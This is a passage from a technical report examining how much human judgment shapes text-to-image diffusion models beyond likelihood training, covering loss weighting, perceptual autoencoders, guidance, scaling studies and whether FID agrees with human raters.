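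With one of the two variance settings that Ho and colleagues describe, the true bound weights an error at the second-lowest noise level about 27 times as heavily as an equal error at the highest. To see what the network learns from nearly clean pictures, they split the code length of their best-looking model into two parts. Describing a picture to within a typical error of 0.95 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale took 1.78 bits per dimension, and correcting the remaining error took another 1.97. More than half of the code length was therefore used for differences of about one brightness level, which people can't see.

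Likelihood counts the bits that encode invisible detail the same as any others. A developer who drops the weighting factors decides, in effect, that this detail should matter less. Ho and colleagues gave a more technical reason for dropping them, which was to let the network concentrate on the harder task of denoising very noisy pictures. They used no ratings, but they kept the change because it produced better samples.

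Such a loss may still count as likelihood training, but on a modified dataset. Kingma and Gao proved this for any weighting that never decreases as the noise increases. Suppose a loss gives errors a weight of 0.2 below some noise level $A$ and 1 above it. This is the same as a weight of 0.2 everywhere plus another 0.8 above $A$. The first part is 0.2 times the ordinary likelihood bound, and the second is 0.8 times the likelihood bound for pictures with noise of level $A$ already added. Any weighting that rises with noise splits up in the same way, so the network is fitting a mixture of clean pictures and noisy copies. The noise hides faint detail in the copies, so the loss puts less weight on learning it.

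The simplified loss in its most common later form does not meet this condition, because its weight peaks at intermediate noise and then falls as noise increases. Kingma and Gao replaced that weighting with one that levels off instead of falling, and their model's FID on 64-by-64 ImageNet images improved from 1.85 to 1.68. So good samples don't require giving up the likelihood interpretation entirely. But Kingma and Gao chose their weighting by comparing sample quality, and the theory alone would not have determined which one to use.

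Esser and colleagues made a similar choice for Stable Diffusion 3, whose training they describe as biased towards "perceptually relevant scales". Instead of drawing the noise fraction $t$ evenly between 0 and 1, they drew it from a bell-shaped distribution on the log-odds scale:

$$\pi(t)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\;t(1-t)}\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{t}{1-t}\right)^2\right)$$

A blend with 50% noise then appears about four times as often as one with 10% noise, and about 150 times as often as one with 2%. The argument was again that prediction is harder at intermediate noise levels, because the best prediction at either extreme is simply an average.

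They chose this setting after training 61 variants of the loss on each of two datasets. The variants' losses were not comparable, so they ranked the models by FID and by CLIP score, which estimates how well an image matches its caption. The chosen variant had an average rank of 1.54, against 5.67 for even sampling. On ImageNet, another variant had a better CLIP score than the chosen one, 0.256 to 0.250, but a worse FID, 80.4 to 45.8. The judgment built into this loss therefore came partly from CLIP, which learned from captions that people had written.

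More recently, Shen, Gan and Ling (2025) also wrote, in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, that models with better likelihoods often have slightly worse FIDs. The starkest example in their comparison is W-PCDM, an earlier model. With a likelihood weighting, it scored 2.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and had an FID of 6.23. With a weighting designed for sample quality, its FID improved to 2.42, but its likelihood score worsened to 10.31 bits per dimension. Uncompressed images take 8 bits per dimension, so by this measure, compressing images with the second version would make them larger.

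Shen and colleagues' own two models are weaker evidence. They differ in how much noise remains in the cleanest training pictures. The first scores 2.78 bits per dimension with an FID of 9.42, and the second scores 2.50 with an FID of 10.18. The apparent trade-off depends on a new bound that the researchers derived, which gives the second model its better likelihood score. On the standard ELBO that model scores 3.99, which would make it worse on both measures. The researchers also found the two models' samples visually indistinguishable. A better model can improve on both measures, as the likelihood-weighted W-PCDM does over the older VDM, which scored 2.65 bits with an FID of 7.60. The conflict is clearest when researchers keep the network's size fixed and change only the weighting, which sets what training prioritizes.

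### The decoder that draws the details

Latent models discard much of the detail that people can't see before likelihood training begins. Stable Diffusion 3's autoencoder, for example, turns the roughly 3.1 million colour values in a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture into a grid of about 262,000 numbers, one twelfth as many. The decoder has to fill in the missing detail, so developers' choices about its training affect the texture of every picture.

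An autoencoder trained only to minimise the squared error of each pixel would blur whatever it couldn't recover exactly. If the compressed grid records that part of a picture is grass but not where each blade is, the guess with the lowest average error is a smooth green patch, which looks wrong to people. The original latent diffusion design, on which Stable Diffusion is based, therefore adds a perceptual loss called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) and a network trained to tell reconstructions from real pictures.

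LPIPS compares two images by the features that an image-recognition network computes from them:

$$d(x,\hat x)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l\odot\big(\phi_l(x)_{hw}-\phi_l(\hat x)_{hw}\big)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi_l(x)_{hw}$ is the list of features at layer $l$ of the network and position $(h,w)$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, and $w_l$ sets how much each feature counts. In LPIPS, these weights were fitted to human judgments. People saw a small image patch with two distorted copies and chose the copy that looked closer to the original.

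These judgments concern similarity, not liking. An ugly picture that comes through compression unchanged gets a perfect LPIPS score, so the loss helps mostly with realism. Still, they are human ratings, and they shape the autoencoder, which developers usually treat as neutral. Esser and colleagues compared autoencoders with 4, 8 and 16 numbers at each grid position, using perceptual distance among other measures. The distance between original and reconstruction fell from 0.85 with 4 numbers to 0.45 with 16, and they chose 16. They point out that the autoencoder limits how good the final pictures can be, however well the flow model learns.

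Some models, such as Kingma and Gao's VDM++, avoid this step by working directly on pixels. VDM++ generates images of a requested ImageNet category rather than following a written prompt, and without guidance it reached an FID of 2.40 at 256 by 256 pixels. DiT-XL/2, a latent model that uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, scored 9.62 in the same table. The two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to measure the effect of the decoder, but VDM++'s score shows that a model can get a low FID without any human similarity judgments in its image encoder. VDM++ is still not strictly trained on likelihood alone, because its loss weighting was specially chosen.

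### How guidance changes the distribution

Even a model with an exact likelihood loss usually doesn't show people ordinary samples from what it has learned. Developers apply classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt. During training they leave out the prompt for a share of the pictures, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without it. (For Stable Diffusion 3, Esser and colleagues dropped each of the three text encoders' outputs 46.3% of the time. If the drops were independent, about 10% of training examples had no prompt at all.) At each sampling step, the network then makes two estimates of the noise, and the sampler combines them:

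$$\tilde\epsilon(z,c)=\epsilon_\theta(z)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the noisy picture, $c$ is the prompt and $s$ is the guidance strength. With $s=1$ the formula returns the ordinary estimate given the prompt. Larger values of $s$ move the estimate further in the direction the prompt shifted it.

To see what this does to the distribution, note that the ideal noise estimate is proportional to $-\nabla_z\log p(z)$, which is the direction that makes the noisy picture less probable. The combined estimate therefore corresponds to the log-probability $\log p(z)+s\,[\log p(z\mid c)-\log p(z)]$. By Bayes' rule, the bracket equals $\log p(c\mid z)$ minus a constant, so guidance aims for

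$$p_s(z\mid c)\ \propto\ p(z)\,p(c\mid z)^s\ \propto\ p(z\mid c)\,p(c\mid z)^{s-1}$$

Suppose an unguided model asked for "a red fox" produces clear portraits and distant foxes behind leaves equally often, and the caption is four times as probable for a portrait. Guidance with $s=3$ multiplies the ratio of portraits to distant foxes by $4^2=16$, so portraits make up 94% of the output instead of 50%. The formula holds separately at each noise level, so the final pictures follow it only approximately, but they do become clearer and less varied.

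This is the preference-weighted distribution again, with $\log p(c\mid z)$ as the reward and $\beta=1/(s-1)$. The reward is the model's own estimate of how well the picture fits the caption, so guidance needs no ratings. However, $s$ still has to be chosen, either by a person or with an automatic score.

The benefit varies greatly between models. Kingma and Gao collected these FIDs for ImageNet pictures at 256 by 256 pixels:

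| Model | Learns from | FID without guidance | FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | Autoencoder's grid | 9.62 | 2.27 |
| MDT | Autoencoder's grid | 6.23 | 1.79 |
| Simple Diffusion (U-ViT) | Pixels | 2.77 | 2.44 |
| VDM++ | Pixels | 2.40 | 2.12 |

For the two pixel models, even the small gain is doubtful. The table compares generated pictures with the training set, but against held-out pictures, guidance worsened VDM++'s FID from 3.36 to 3.69 and Simple Diffusion's by the same amount. VDM++'s Inception score, which is higher when a classifier can label pictures confidently, rose from 225 to 268. Sharpening would be expected to have both effects, because it makes each picture easier to recognise but moves the whole set away from the real distribution.

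It is less obvious why following the prompt more closely should also repair distorted or incoherent pictures. Karczewski and colleagues cite Karras and colleagues (2024), who argue that guidance works because it limits outliers, meaning samples that would be very improbable under the true distribution. Likelihood training penalizes a model more for missing real pictures than for producing bad ones, so a network of limited size spreads its probability too widely, and some of it falls on outliers.

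Karras and colleagues tested this idea by guiding a model "with a bad version of itself", a method now known as autoguidance. Both estimates use the same prompt, but the second comes from a smaller or less thoroughly trained network:

$$\tilde\epsilon(z,c)=\epsilon_{\text{weak}}(z,c)+s\,\big[\epsilon_{\text{good}}(z,c)-\epsilon_{\text{weak}}(z,c)\big]$$

The weak model tends to make the same mistakes as the good one, only larger. Where the good model's prediction is more definite, the sampler moves further in that direction, which tends to be away from the shared mistakes. Nothing changes where the two predictions match. Both models receive the same prompt, so any improvement must come from correcting the fit, not from emphasising the prompt.

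On this view, guidance partly compensates for imperfect likelihood training. This would explain why the models with the best unguided FIDs gain least from guidance, and perhaps why larger models tend to need less of it. It would also count in favour of likelihood training, because some of the apparent preference for clean pictures that guidance adds would already be present in a perfectly fitted model. But this can't fully explain the usual kind of guidance, which also reduces variety that exists in the data. Simply moving the sampler towards higher probability doesn't work either, since Karczewski and colleagues found that this produces cartoons and blurry images.

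### A vote on the noise schedule

In at least one case, developers of a base model asked people directly which images they preferred. A given amount of noise hides less in a large picture than in a small one, because neighbouring pixels carry overlapping information and the network can average over them. When Esser and colleagues moved from 256-pixel to 1,024-pixel images, they therefore needed to shift training and sampling towards higher noise. They mapped each noise fraction $t$ to

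$$t'=\frac{\alpha t}{1+(\alpha-1)t}$$

With $\alpha=3$, a fraction of 0.5 becomes 0.75, and 0.1 becomes 0.25. For pictures of a single flat colour, $\alpha$ should equal the ratio of the side lengths, which is 4 here. Real pictures are not a single colour, so the team generated images with several values of $\alpha$ and ran a human preference study. People strongly preferred values above 1.5 but cared less about differences among the higher ones. The team chose 3 and used it for both training and sampling at the larger size.

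They applied DPO only after this. The base models that lost to their tuned copies in the vote described at the start had therefore already benefited from human preference, in a very limited form. A study that sets one number can't teach a model which compositions or faces people like, but it can still affect every picture, because the noise schedule influences how the sampler forms large shapes and details.

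### What remains in each sense

The table sorts these steps by whether they belong to likelihood alone in the strict or the loose sense.

| Step | Whose judgment it uses | Strict sense | Loose sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking and posting pictures | Photographers and website owners | Remains | Remains |
| Writing captions | Uploaders, or the makers of a captioning model | Remains if no ratings shaped the captions | Remains |
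| Aesthetic filtering | People whose ratings trained the filter | Excluded | Remains |
| Changing the loss weighting | Researchers comparing FID and similar scores | Excluded | Remains |
| Training the autoencoder with LPIPS | People who judged similarity | Excluded | Remains |
| Fine-tuning on hand-picked pictures | Curators | Excluded | Remains |
| Choosing a noise schedule by vote | Raters of generated images | Excluded | Remains |
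| Guidance | Whoever sets its strength | Excluded | Remains |
| Preference tuning | Raters, directly or through a reward model | Excluded | Excluded |

Few well-known text-to-image systems meet the strict definition, so we mostly have to infer how well one that did would perform. We also can't tell from a list of the steps how much each one contributes. The amount of human input is a poor guide, since Ho and colleagues cut FID by three quarters when they simplified the loss, without using any ratings. A step's contribution can also depend on how well the rest of the pipeline works. Guidance, for instance, lowers DiT-XL/2's FID by more than seven points but VDM++'s by less than a third of a point. To measure how aesthetic filtering affects human preference, for example, someone would have to train the same model on filtered and unfiltered pictures, sample from both in the same way, and ask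 people to choose between the results.

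## What happens to human ratings as models grow

A scaling study trains several versions of one model that differ mainly in size and amount of training. If people then compare the images, the study can test whether more likelihood training brings a model closer to human preference. When Esser and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion 3, human ratings improved as validation loss fell. This is good evidence that people prefer better-trained base models, but it doesn't tell us how much of the remaining gap to human preference further scaling could close. Two large studies from 2026 measure the effects of scale more precisely, but they fit their curves to automatic measures instead of human votes.

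### Human ratings of Stable Diffusion 3

Esser and colleagues describe each model's size by its depth, the number of attention blocks. They widened the network in proportion to its depth, so the parameter count grows roughly with the cube of the depth. The depth-24 model has 2 billion parameters and the depth-38 model has 8 billion. The same rule gives about 0.8 billion for depth 18.

The study trained each model for 500,000 steps on 256-pixel images, with 4,096 images per step. Training compute reached $5\times10^{22}$ FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications). Every 50,000 steps, the study measured the validation loss on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. It averaged this loss over evenly spaced noise levels, excluding pure noise.

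This average weights the noise levels equally, so, like the simplified losses described earlier, it emphasizes faint detail less than the likelihood bound does.

Validation loss fell smoothly as the models grew and trained for longer. As it fell, human preference ratings improved, as did scores on two automatic tests of prompt adherence, GenEval and T2I-CompBench. The team calls validation loss a "strong predictor of overall model performance" and saw no sign that the improvement was levelling off. A smaller study of video models also found that human preference rose as the loss fell.

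The paper's text doesn't give a correlation coefficient for the human preference plot, the number of raters or the question they were asked. Without the question, we can't tell whether larger models won because their pictures looked better or because the pictures matched the prompt more closely. We also can't tell how many more votes a model gets for a given drop in loss.

The relationship also depends on keeping the training method fixed. Different variants have losses that are not comparable, and Esser and colleagues warn that the losses do not necessarily track image quality. Within one method, however, a lower loss means that the network predicts better.

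In the vote described at the start of this report, people preferred the preference-tuned copy at both 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. Making the base model four times as large did not remove the benefit of preference tuning, which also limits what we can conclude from the trend.

### Larger models follow prompts better

The clearest numbers from the Stable Diffusion 3 study are the GenEval scores, which measure prompt adherence alone. These are the scores of the base models at 512 pixels, as the share of prompts that each model got right:

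| Test | Depth 18 (about 0.8 billion) | Depth 24 (2 billion) | Depth 30 (about 4 billion) | Depth 38 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 97% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Two objects | 72% | 74% | 80% | 84% |
| Counting | 52% | 63% | 65% | 66% |
| Colours | 78% | 67% | 73% | 74% |
| Position | 16% | 34% | 33% | 40% |
| Matching colours to objects | 34% | 36% | 37% | 43% |
| Overall | 58% | 62% | 64% | 68% |

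A roughly tenfold increase in parameters raised the overall score by ten percentage points. Most of the gain came from prompts that require the model to combine things, such as placing one object to the left of another. The smallest model could already draw a single object almost every time, and the score for colours fell. The table doesn't measure realism or aesthetic preference, since an ugly picture can pass all of these tests.

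Increasing model size is also only one way to raise such scores. In the caption experiment described earlier, mixing machine-written captions with the originals raised a smaller model's GenEval score by about 6.5 points, roughly two thirds of the gain from the tenfold increase in size here. *Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 82% for an Adobe model that uses only 2 billion of its 11 billion parameters for each token, compared with 68% for Stable Diffusion 3's 8-billion-parameter base model. The two systems differ in architecture and data, among other things, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that a larger network isn't necessarily better at following prompts.

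*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) introduced Google's Imagen, which encodes its prompts with a language model. Enlarging this language model improved fidelity and prompt adherence much more than enlarging the image model did. Because the language model was trained only on text, this improvement didn't come from a better fit to the distribution of images, but it also required no ratings of images.

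Switching off Stable Diffusion 3's largest text encoder left its aesthetic ratings unchanged but hurt prompt adherence slightly and spelling more. This was a milder test than replacing Imagen's only language model with a smaller one, because Stable Diffusion 3 still had two other text encoders and its training had prepared it for missing ones. Both results suggest that prompt adherence depends heavily on how well a system represents language, but they differ on whether a stronger text encoder also makes the pictures look better.

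### Evidence on realism and image quality

The earlier *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares versions of Google's Parti with 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters on image quality as well as prompt adherence. Parti is an autoregressive model that represents each 256-pixel image as 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192, so its training loss is the exact negative log-likelihood of the tokens.

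Zero-shot FID on COCO (measured without training on that collection) fell from 14.10 for the smallest model to 7.23 for the largest. Yu and colleagues report that image quality and the match with the text improved consistently. They also asked people to compare the 3-billion- and 20-billion-parameter models on PartiPrompts, a set of about 1,600 prompts they wrote and collected for the purpose. The prompts range from "a rabbit" to a 67-word description of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The researchers broke down the results by subject and type of difficulty.

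A vote between two model sizes can't show whether the gain was steady or slowed sharply before 20 billion parameters. For each prompt, Parti generated 16 images and used a separate network, CoCa, to rank them by how well they matched the text. If raters see the top-ranked image, a model with more varied output may gain more from this ranking than one that produces similar pictures.

The evidence is therefore strongest for prompt adherence, where GenEval gives separate results for several model sizes. Falling FIDs suggest that realism also improves with size, though FID has weaknesses, which the next section discusses. The evidence is weakest for aesthetic preference, because the Stable Diffusion 3 plot may combine it with other judgments.

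### What the newest scaling laws measure

ABRA, by Chickering and colleagues at Luma AI, is a cleaner test of scale, with no fine-tuning or preference tuning. The team trained six models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters, using between about $10^{19}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOPs. All six had the same frozen text encoder, and the team adjusted the training settings for model size using a method they had checked on the smaller models.

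They mainly asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. They measured data in image tokens, with a 512-pixel picture taking up 1,024. For the lowest loss, they recommended about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the usual figure for language models. Li and colleagues had earlier tracked benchmark scores as models grew, in work including *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), but did not look for the best division of compute.

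According to the fitted curve, a thousandfold increase in compute reduced the loss by only about 9%. Most of the loss comes from information no model could recover, because even a perfect network can do little better than guess an average when a picture is almost clean or almost pure noise.

Images can change a lot even when the loss falls by a small percentage. Chickering and colleagues also measured the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which uses the same classifier features as FID but compares the two sets without assuming a bell-shaped distribution. In their fit, KID is proportional to $C^{-0.11}$, where $C$ is compute, so a thousandfold increase in compute cuts KID by about 53% and the loss by 9%.

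This also affects how we should read the claim that using extra training data has almost no downside. With compute held fixed, training a smaller model on twice the recommended number of tokens per parameter raised the loss by less than 0.5%. But the loss changes so slowly with compute that a 0.5% increase is equivalent to losing about 30% of the compute. The actual penalty may be well below that, but it is easy to underestimate from the percentage alone.

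Ge and colleagues give an explicit formula for the loss. They fitted it to 36 training runs on 256-pixel images, using up to $2.2\times10^{21}$ FLOPs:

$$\hat L(N,D)=0.126+5.28\,N^{-0.315}+33.8\,D^{-0.336}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters active for each token and $D$ is the number of image tokens. The constant 0.126 is the estimated loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the loss added by a finite model and finite data.

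The formula gives a loss of about 0.157 for a model with 100 million active parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, and 0.139 for one with 2 billion active parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The total loss falls by 11%, but the part above the constant, which is the error that better training could remove, falls by 58%.

Raw losses are a poor way to rank different systems. At about $10^{21}$ FLOPs, the fitted loss is roughly 0.62 for ABRA and 0.14 for Chimera. The two studies used different autoencoders, data and noise distributions, so these losses measure different prediction tasks, and the gap does not mean that Chimera's pictures are four times better.

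Ge and colleagues argue that pre-training should be judged by its loss, because FID and similar scores also depend on the sampler, the guidance and any later tuning. That makes sense for choosing a model's size within one project. But their argument depends on lower loss producing a model that people will like more, and their scaling curves don't test this. They assessed the finished image model on GenEval and DPG-Bench, which both measure prompt adherence.

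### Different measures favour different models

ABRA's results make this assumption harder to accept without human ratings. Chickering and colleagues tested FID, KID, CLIPScore and CMMD, which compares sets of pictures using CLIP's features. All four improved predictably with compute, but the best number of tokens per parameter for a given amount of compute depended on the measure.

Training compute is approximately $C=6ND$. If the best number of tokens per parameter is $k$, then $D=kN$ and the best model size is

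$$N=\sqrt{\frac{C}{6k}}$$

The table applies this to a budget of $10^{21}$ FLOPs, using the average value of $k$ for each measure. The sizes are approximate because $k$ also changes with compute.

| Measure | Best tokens per parameter | Model size at $10^{21}$ FLOPs | As compute grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 153 | 1.04 billion | Favours faster growth in parameters |
| FID | 182 | 0.96 billion | Favours faster growth in data |
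| Loss | about 200 | 0.91 billion | Favours equal growth |
| KID | 257 | 0.81 billion | Favours faster growth in data |
| CMMD | 294 | 0.75 billion | Favours faster growth in parameters |

When compute increases tenfold, the best recipe according to the FID results is to use about 3.6 times as much data and 2.8 times as many parameters, while according to the CMMD results it is 2.7 times as much data and 3.7 times as many parameters. At most one of these recipes can be the best for human preference, and perhaps neither is. Chickering and colleagues say researchers need to study how the measures relate to human preferences.

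The split involves more than prompt adherence versus realism. CLIPScore measures adherence and favours a fairly large model, while CMMD uses the same family of features and favours a small one. Both the choice of features and the way a measure compares them affect the result.

The guidance strength that gave the best score fell as models grew and as they trained for longer. It also differed between measures, so comparing models at one fixed strength could rank them incorrectly.

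This supports the idea that guidance partly compensates for a poor fit. If the trend continued, a large enough model might produce good pictures with little or no guidance, which would be closer to a strict test of likelihood training alone. But the guidance strength that gives the best FID is the one that makes the pictures most like the reference set. People might still prefer the clearer, less varied pictures that stronger guidance produces.

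### Larger models cost more to sample

A larger model may also win a vote because it uses more computation per picture. In *Bigger is not Always Better*, Mei, Tu and Delbracio (2024) compared text-to-image diffusion models using the same amount of computation for sampling and found that smaller models often produced better results than larger ones. This also held with other samplers and for distilled models, which are trained to generate pictures in fewer steps.

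This is because a small model can take many more denoising steps with the same compute. If one model has five times as many parameters as another, each of its steps takes roughly five times as much compute, so the smaller model can take about 50 steps with the compute the larger one uses for 10.

Esser and colleagues found that larger models lose less of their CLIP score when sampled with fewer steps, which partly offsets the extra compute each step takes. Cutting the number of steps from 50 to 5 lowered the score of their depth-15 model by 4.30% and that of their depth-38 model by only 2.71%. But the depth-38 model has about 16 times as many parameters, so its 5 steps still take about as much compute as 80 steps of the smaller model.

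Scale may still help. Comparing models at the same number of steps shows what each one has learned, which is the question here. A company choosing a model for its customers might reasonably care more about Mei and colleagues' comparison, which accounts for the extra compute that larger models need.

### Other explanations for the trend

The studies differ in more than size, as this table shows. The table also includes an experiment from *Several questions of visual generation in 2024*, in which Gu (2024) trained four models and used the smaller three to predict the loss of the largest.

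| Study | Model sizes | Training | Data | Scaling measures | Human comparison of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esser and colleagues | Up to 8 billion | Up to $5\times10^{22}$ FLOPs | Filtered for aesthetics, half of captions machine-written | Validation loss, GenEval, T2I-CompBench | Yes |
| Chickering and colleagues | 60 million to 2 billion | $10^{19}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOPs | Web images, many with new captions | Loss, FID, KID, CLIPScore, CMMD | No |
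| Ge and colleagues | 55 million to 4 billion active | Up to $2.2\times10^{21}$ FLOPs | Curated images | Loss | Not used for the scaling laws |
| Yu and colleagues | 350 million to 20 billion | 450,000 steps of 8,192 examples | Web images and labelled pictures | FID | 3 billion against 20 billion |
| Gu | 32 million to 671 million | Batches of 1,024 images | 700 million image–text pairs | Weighted loss | No |

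Data filtering matters most for the Stable Diffusion 3 result. As a model grows, its output should become more like its training data, which Esser and colleagues had filtered for aesthetics. Some of the improvement in ratings may therefore come from larger models learning more accurately what the filter selected for. Training larger models on unfiltered pictures would probably still improve realism, but it might improve aesthetic ratings less, because the models would also learn to produce more realistic versions of dull snapshots.

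New captions have a similar effect on prompt adherence. Detailed captions give the network more information about positions, colours and backgrounds, and a larger network may be better able to use it. The GenEval gains from scale might therefore have been smaller with the original captions alone. The ABRA results can't show whether this is true, because all of its models trained on the same mixture of long, short and original captions.

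Training settings can distort a comparison too. Ge and colleagues repeated their image study without adjusting the learning rate for model size. Several large models then had sudden spikes in loss, and the estimated best model size grew with compute as $C^{0.588}$ instead of $C^{0.505}$. Esser and colleagues used the same settings for every size, except that they had to change the largest model's learning rate partway through to stop training from failing. If this left some models poorly tuned, the plot may understate or overstate the benefit of size.

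The hardest problem is that the correlation comes from models in a single family. Almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with anything else that does. For example, on Chickering and colleagues' fitted curves, the correlation between loss and KID at $10^{19}$, $10^{20}$, $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOPs is 0.99. The amount of electricity used for training would probably also predict human ratings quite well, even though it isn't the reason people prefer the images.

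Within one model family, a lower loss is at least a plausible cause of better images, but across families or loss functions the relationship can disappear or reverse. For example, Ho and colleagues' simplified loss greatly improved FID while making the likelihood bound slightly worse. A developer who knew only that likelihood and quality rise together in scaling studies would have expected the simplified loss to make FID worse.

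Gu recognised this problem in his own experiment. He weighted the loss by the estimated importance of each noise level and could predict the largest model's loss quite accurately. But he cautioned that there was "no direct evidence" that this measure matched human judgment.

He proposed a more direct test in which people would see a generated picture and a real one for the same prompt and say which they prefer. Researchers could then plot each model's win rate against its size, data and compute. Unlike a vote between two models, this would measure how close each model is to a fixed standard.

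Gu expects the win rate to approach 50% as models improve. This matches the earlier prediction for a perfect fit, provided the real pictures come from the same distribution as the training set. If the win rate levelled off at 50%, that would mean likelihood training on that set could raise it no further, though preference tuning still might.

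## Do standard metrics agree with human raters?

Much of the evidence that larger models make better images comes from FID and similar measures of how close a set of generated images is to a set of real ones. These measures are evidence about human preference only if they agree with human judgments. Researchers have tested this by asking people which images look real or which ones they prefer. FID can detect some kinds of damage to images, but it often ranks good models differently from human raters, and changes that people like can worsen a model's score.

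### Which images fool people

Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *HYPE*, showed people 100 images one at a time, half of them generated, and asked whether each was real. An error rate of 50% means people are guessing. Thirty paid evaluators who had passed a qualifying test judged each model. All the models were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which don't use likelihood training. Instead, a generator is trained to produce images that a second network, trained to detect fakes, classifies as real.

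The study's best-known result comes from six sets of generated faces:

| Model | Training faces | Human error rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, truncated | CelebA | 50.7% | 131.7 |
| ProGAN | CelebA | 40.3% | 2.5 |
| StyleGAN, truncated | FFHQ | 27.6% | 13.8 |
| StyleGAN, not truncated | FFHQ | 19.0% | 4.4 |
| BEGAN | CelebA | 10.0% | 67.7 |
| WGAN-GP | CelebA | 3.8% | 43.6 |

The rank correlation between error rate and FID was −0.029. Perfect agreement would be −1, since a lower FID should go with a higher error rate. But the correlation is based on only six results, and it would be −0.8 without the StyleGAN model in the top row, so it is poor evidence that FID is unrelated to human judgment. On five ImageNet categories, the correlation was −0.282, which is weak but in the expected direction.

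The two FFHQ rows are more informative because they come from the same type of model and differ only in sampling. Truncation draws the generator's random input from a narrower range, which gives more typical and less varied faces. It made the faces fool people more often but also tripled the FID.

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger test of the same kind. It compared 41 models: 13 trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on FFHQ faces and 8 on bedroom photographs. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 responses. They found diffusion models the most realistic on every dataset except the faces, where diffusion models and GANs tied. FID, however, often ranked GANs above diffusion models.

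On CIFAR-10, human raters judged images from diffusion models the most realistic, followed by those from GANs, variational autoencoders and normalizing flows. GANs don't train on likelihood, yet they beat both variational autoencoders, which train on the evidence lower bound, and flows, which train on the exact likelihood. Flows can only use reversible operations, which limits what they can learn, so exact likelihood training isn't necessarily what held them back, but it wasn't enough to make their images convincing.

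Outside CIFAR-10, Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between human error rates and any common metric that uses the features of Inception, the classifier behind FID. This alone is weak evidence, because with only eight models a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant. It is more convincing that the same formula agreed much better with the same people when the researchers replaced Inception with DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large, varied set of images.

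Diffusion models might also have scored badly on FID because their images were repetitive, which FID penalizes but people can't judge from one image at a time. Stein and colleagues therefore measured the variety of images within each ImageNet category. GigaGAN was further from the real images' variety than most diffusion models were, yet it had a better FID.

### Why the features matter

Inception learned to sort photographs into 1,000 ImageNet categories, and its features describe what helps with that task. When Stein and colleagues mapped which parts of an image affected FID, the important regions in portraits were typically outside the face. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) describes a related problem: recognition networks learn to ignore changes in texture and sharpness. For example, blurring a photo of a dog doesn't change its category, though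 people notice the blur.

Newer features don't automatically solve this. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) points out that SimCLRv2, another network trained without labels, showed almost no correlation with human judgments in the same data. Researchers needed those judgments to learn that DINOv2 was the better choice. A metric that uses DINOv2 for this reason includes a little human feedback, even though nobody rated images to train the network.

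Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, changed both the features and the formula. Their metric, CMMD, takes its features from CLIP instead of Inception and compares the two sets of images using the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the features of two real images, $y$ and $y'$ are those of two generated ones, and $k$ measures how similar two images are:

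$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The distance is large when images resemble others in their own set more than they resemble images in the other set. CMMD is this distance multiplied by 1,000, with $\sigma$ set to 10.

FID compares only averages and covariances, so it can miss large differences. To show this, Jayasumana and colleagues split a copy of a round cloud of points into four clumps and moved them apart, keeping the overall average and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance between the original and the copy stayed at zero, while the maximum mean discrepancy rose to about 245.

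They then tested the metrics on Muse, a text-to-image model that builds a picture over several rounds of refinement. Raters compared images from the full model with images from a version that stopped early, using 1,633 prompts and three raters for each pair.

| | Full model | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by a majority of raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |
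| KID (lower is better) | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 |

FID gave a better score to the version that people overwhelmingly rejected. KID did too, even though it is also a maximum mean discrepancy, so changing the formula alone isn't enough to match human raters. Similarly, Stein and colleagues found that Fréchet and kernel distances produced nearly the same rankings when computed on the same features.

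FID also improved, from 21.40 to 18.02, when Jayasumana and colleagues visibly damaged Muse's images by replacing a fifth of their tokens at random. CMMD correctly got worse. But CMMD was tested against human raters on only one comparison, between a model and a deliberately weakened copy. That shows that FID can be badly wrong, but not that CMMD can rank two good models correctly.

### Guidance raises votes and worsens FID

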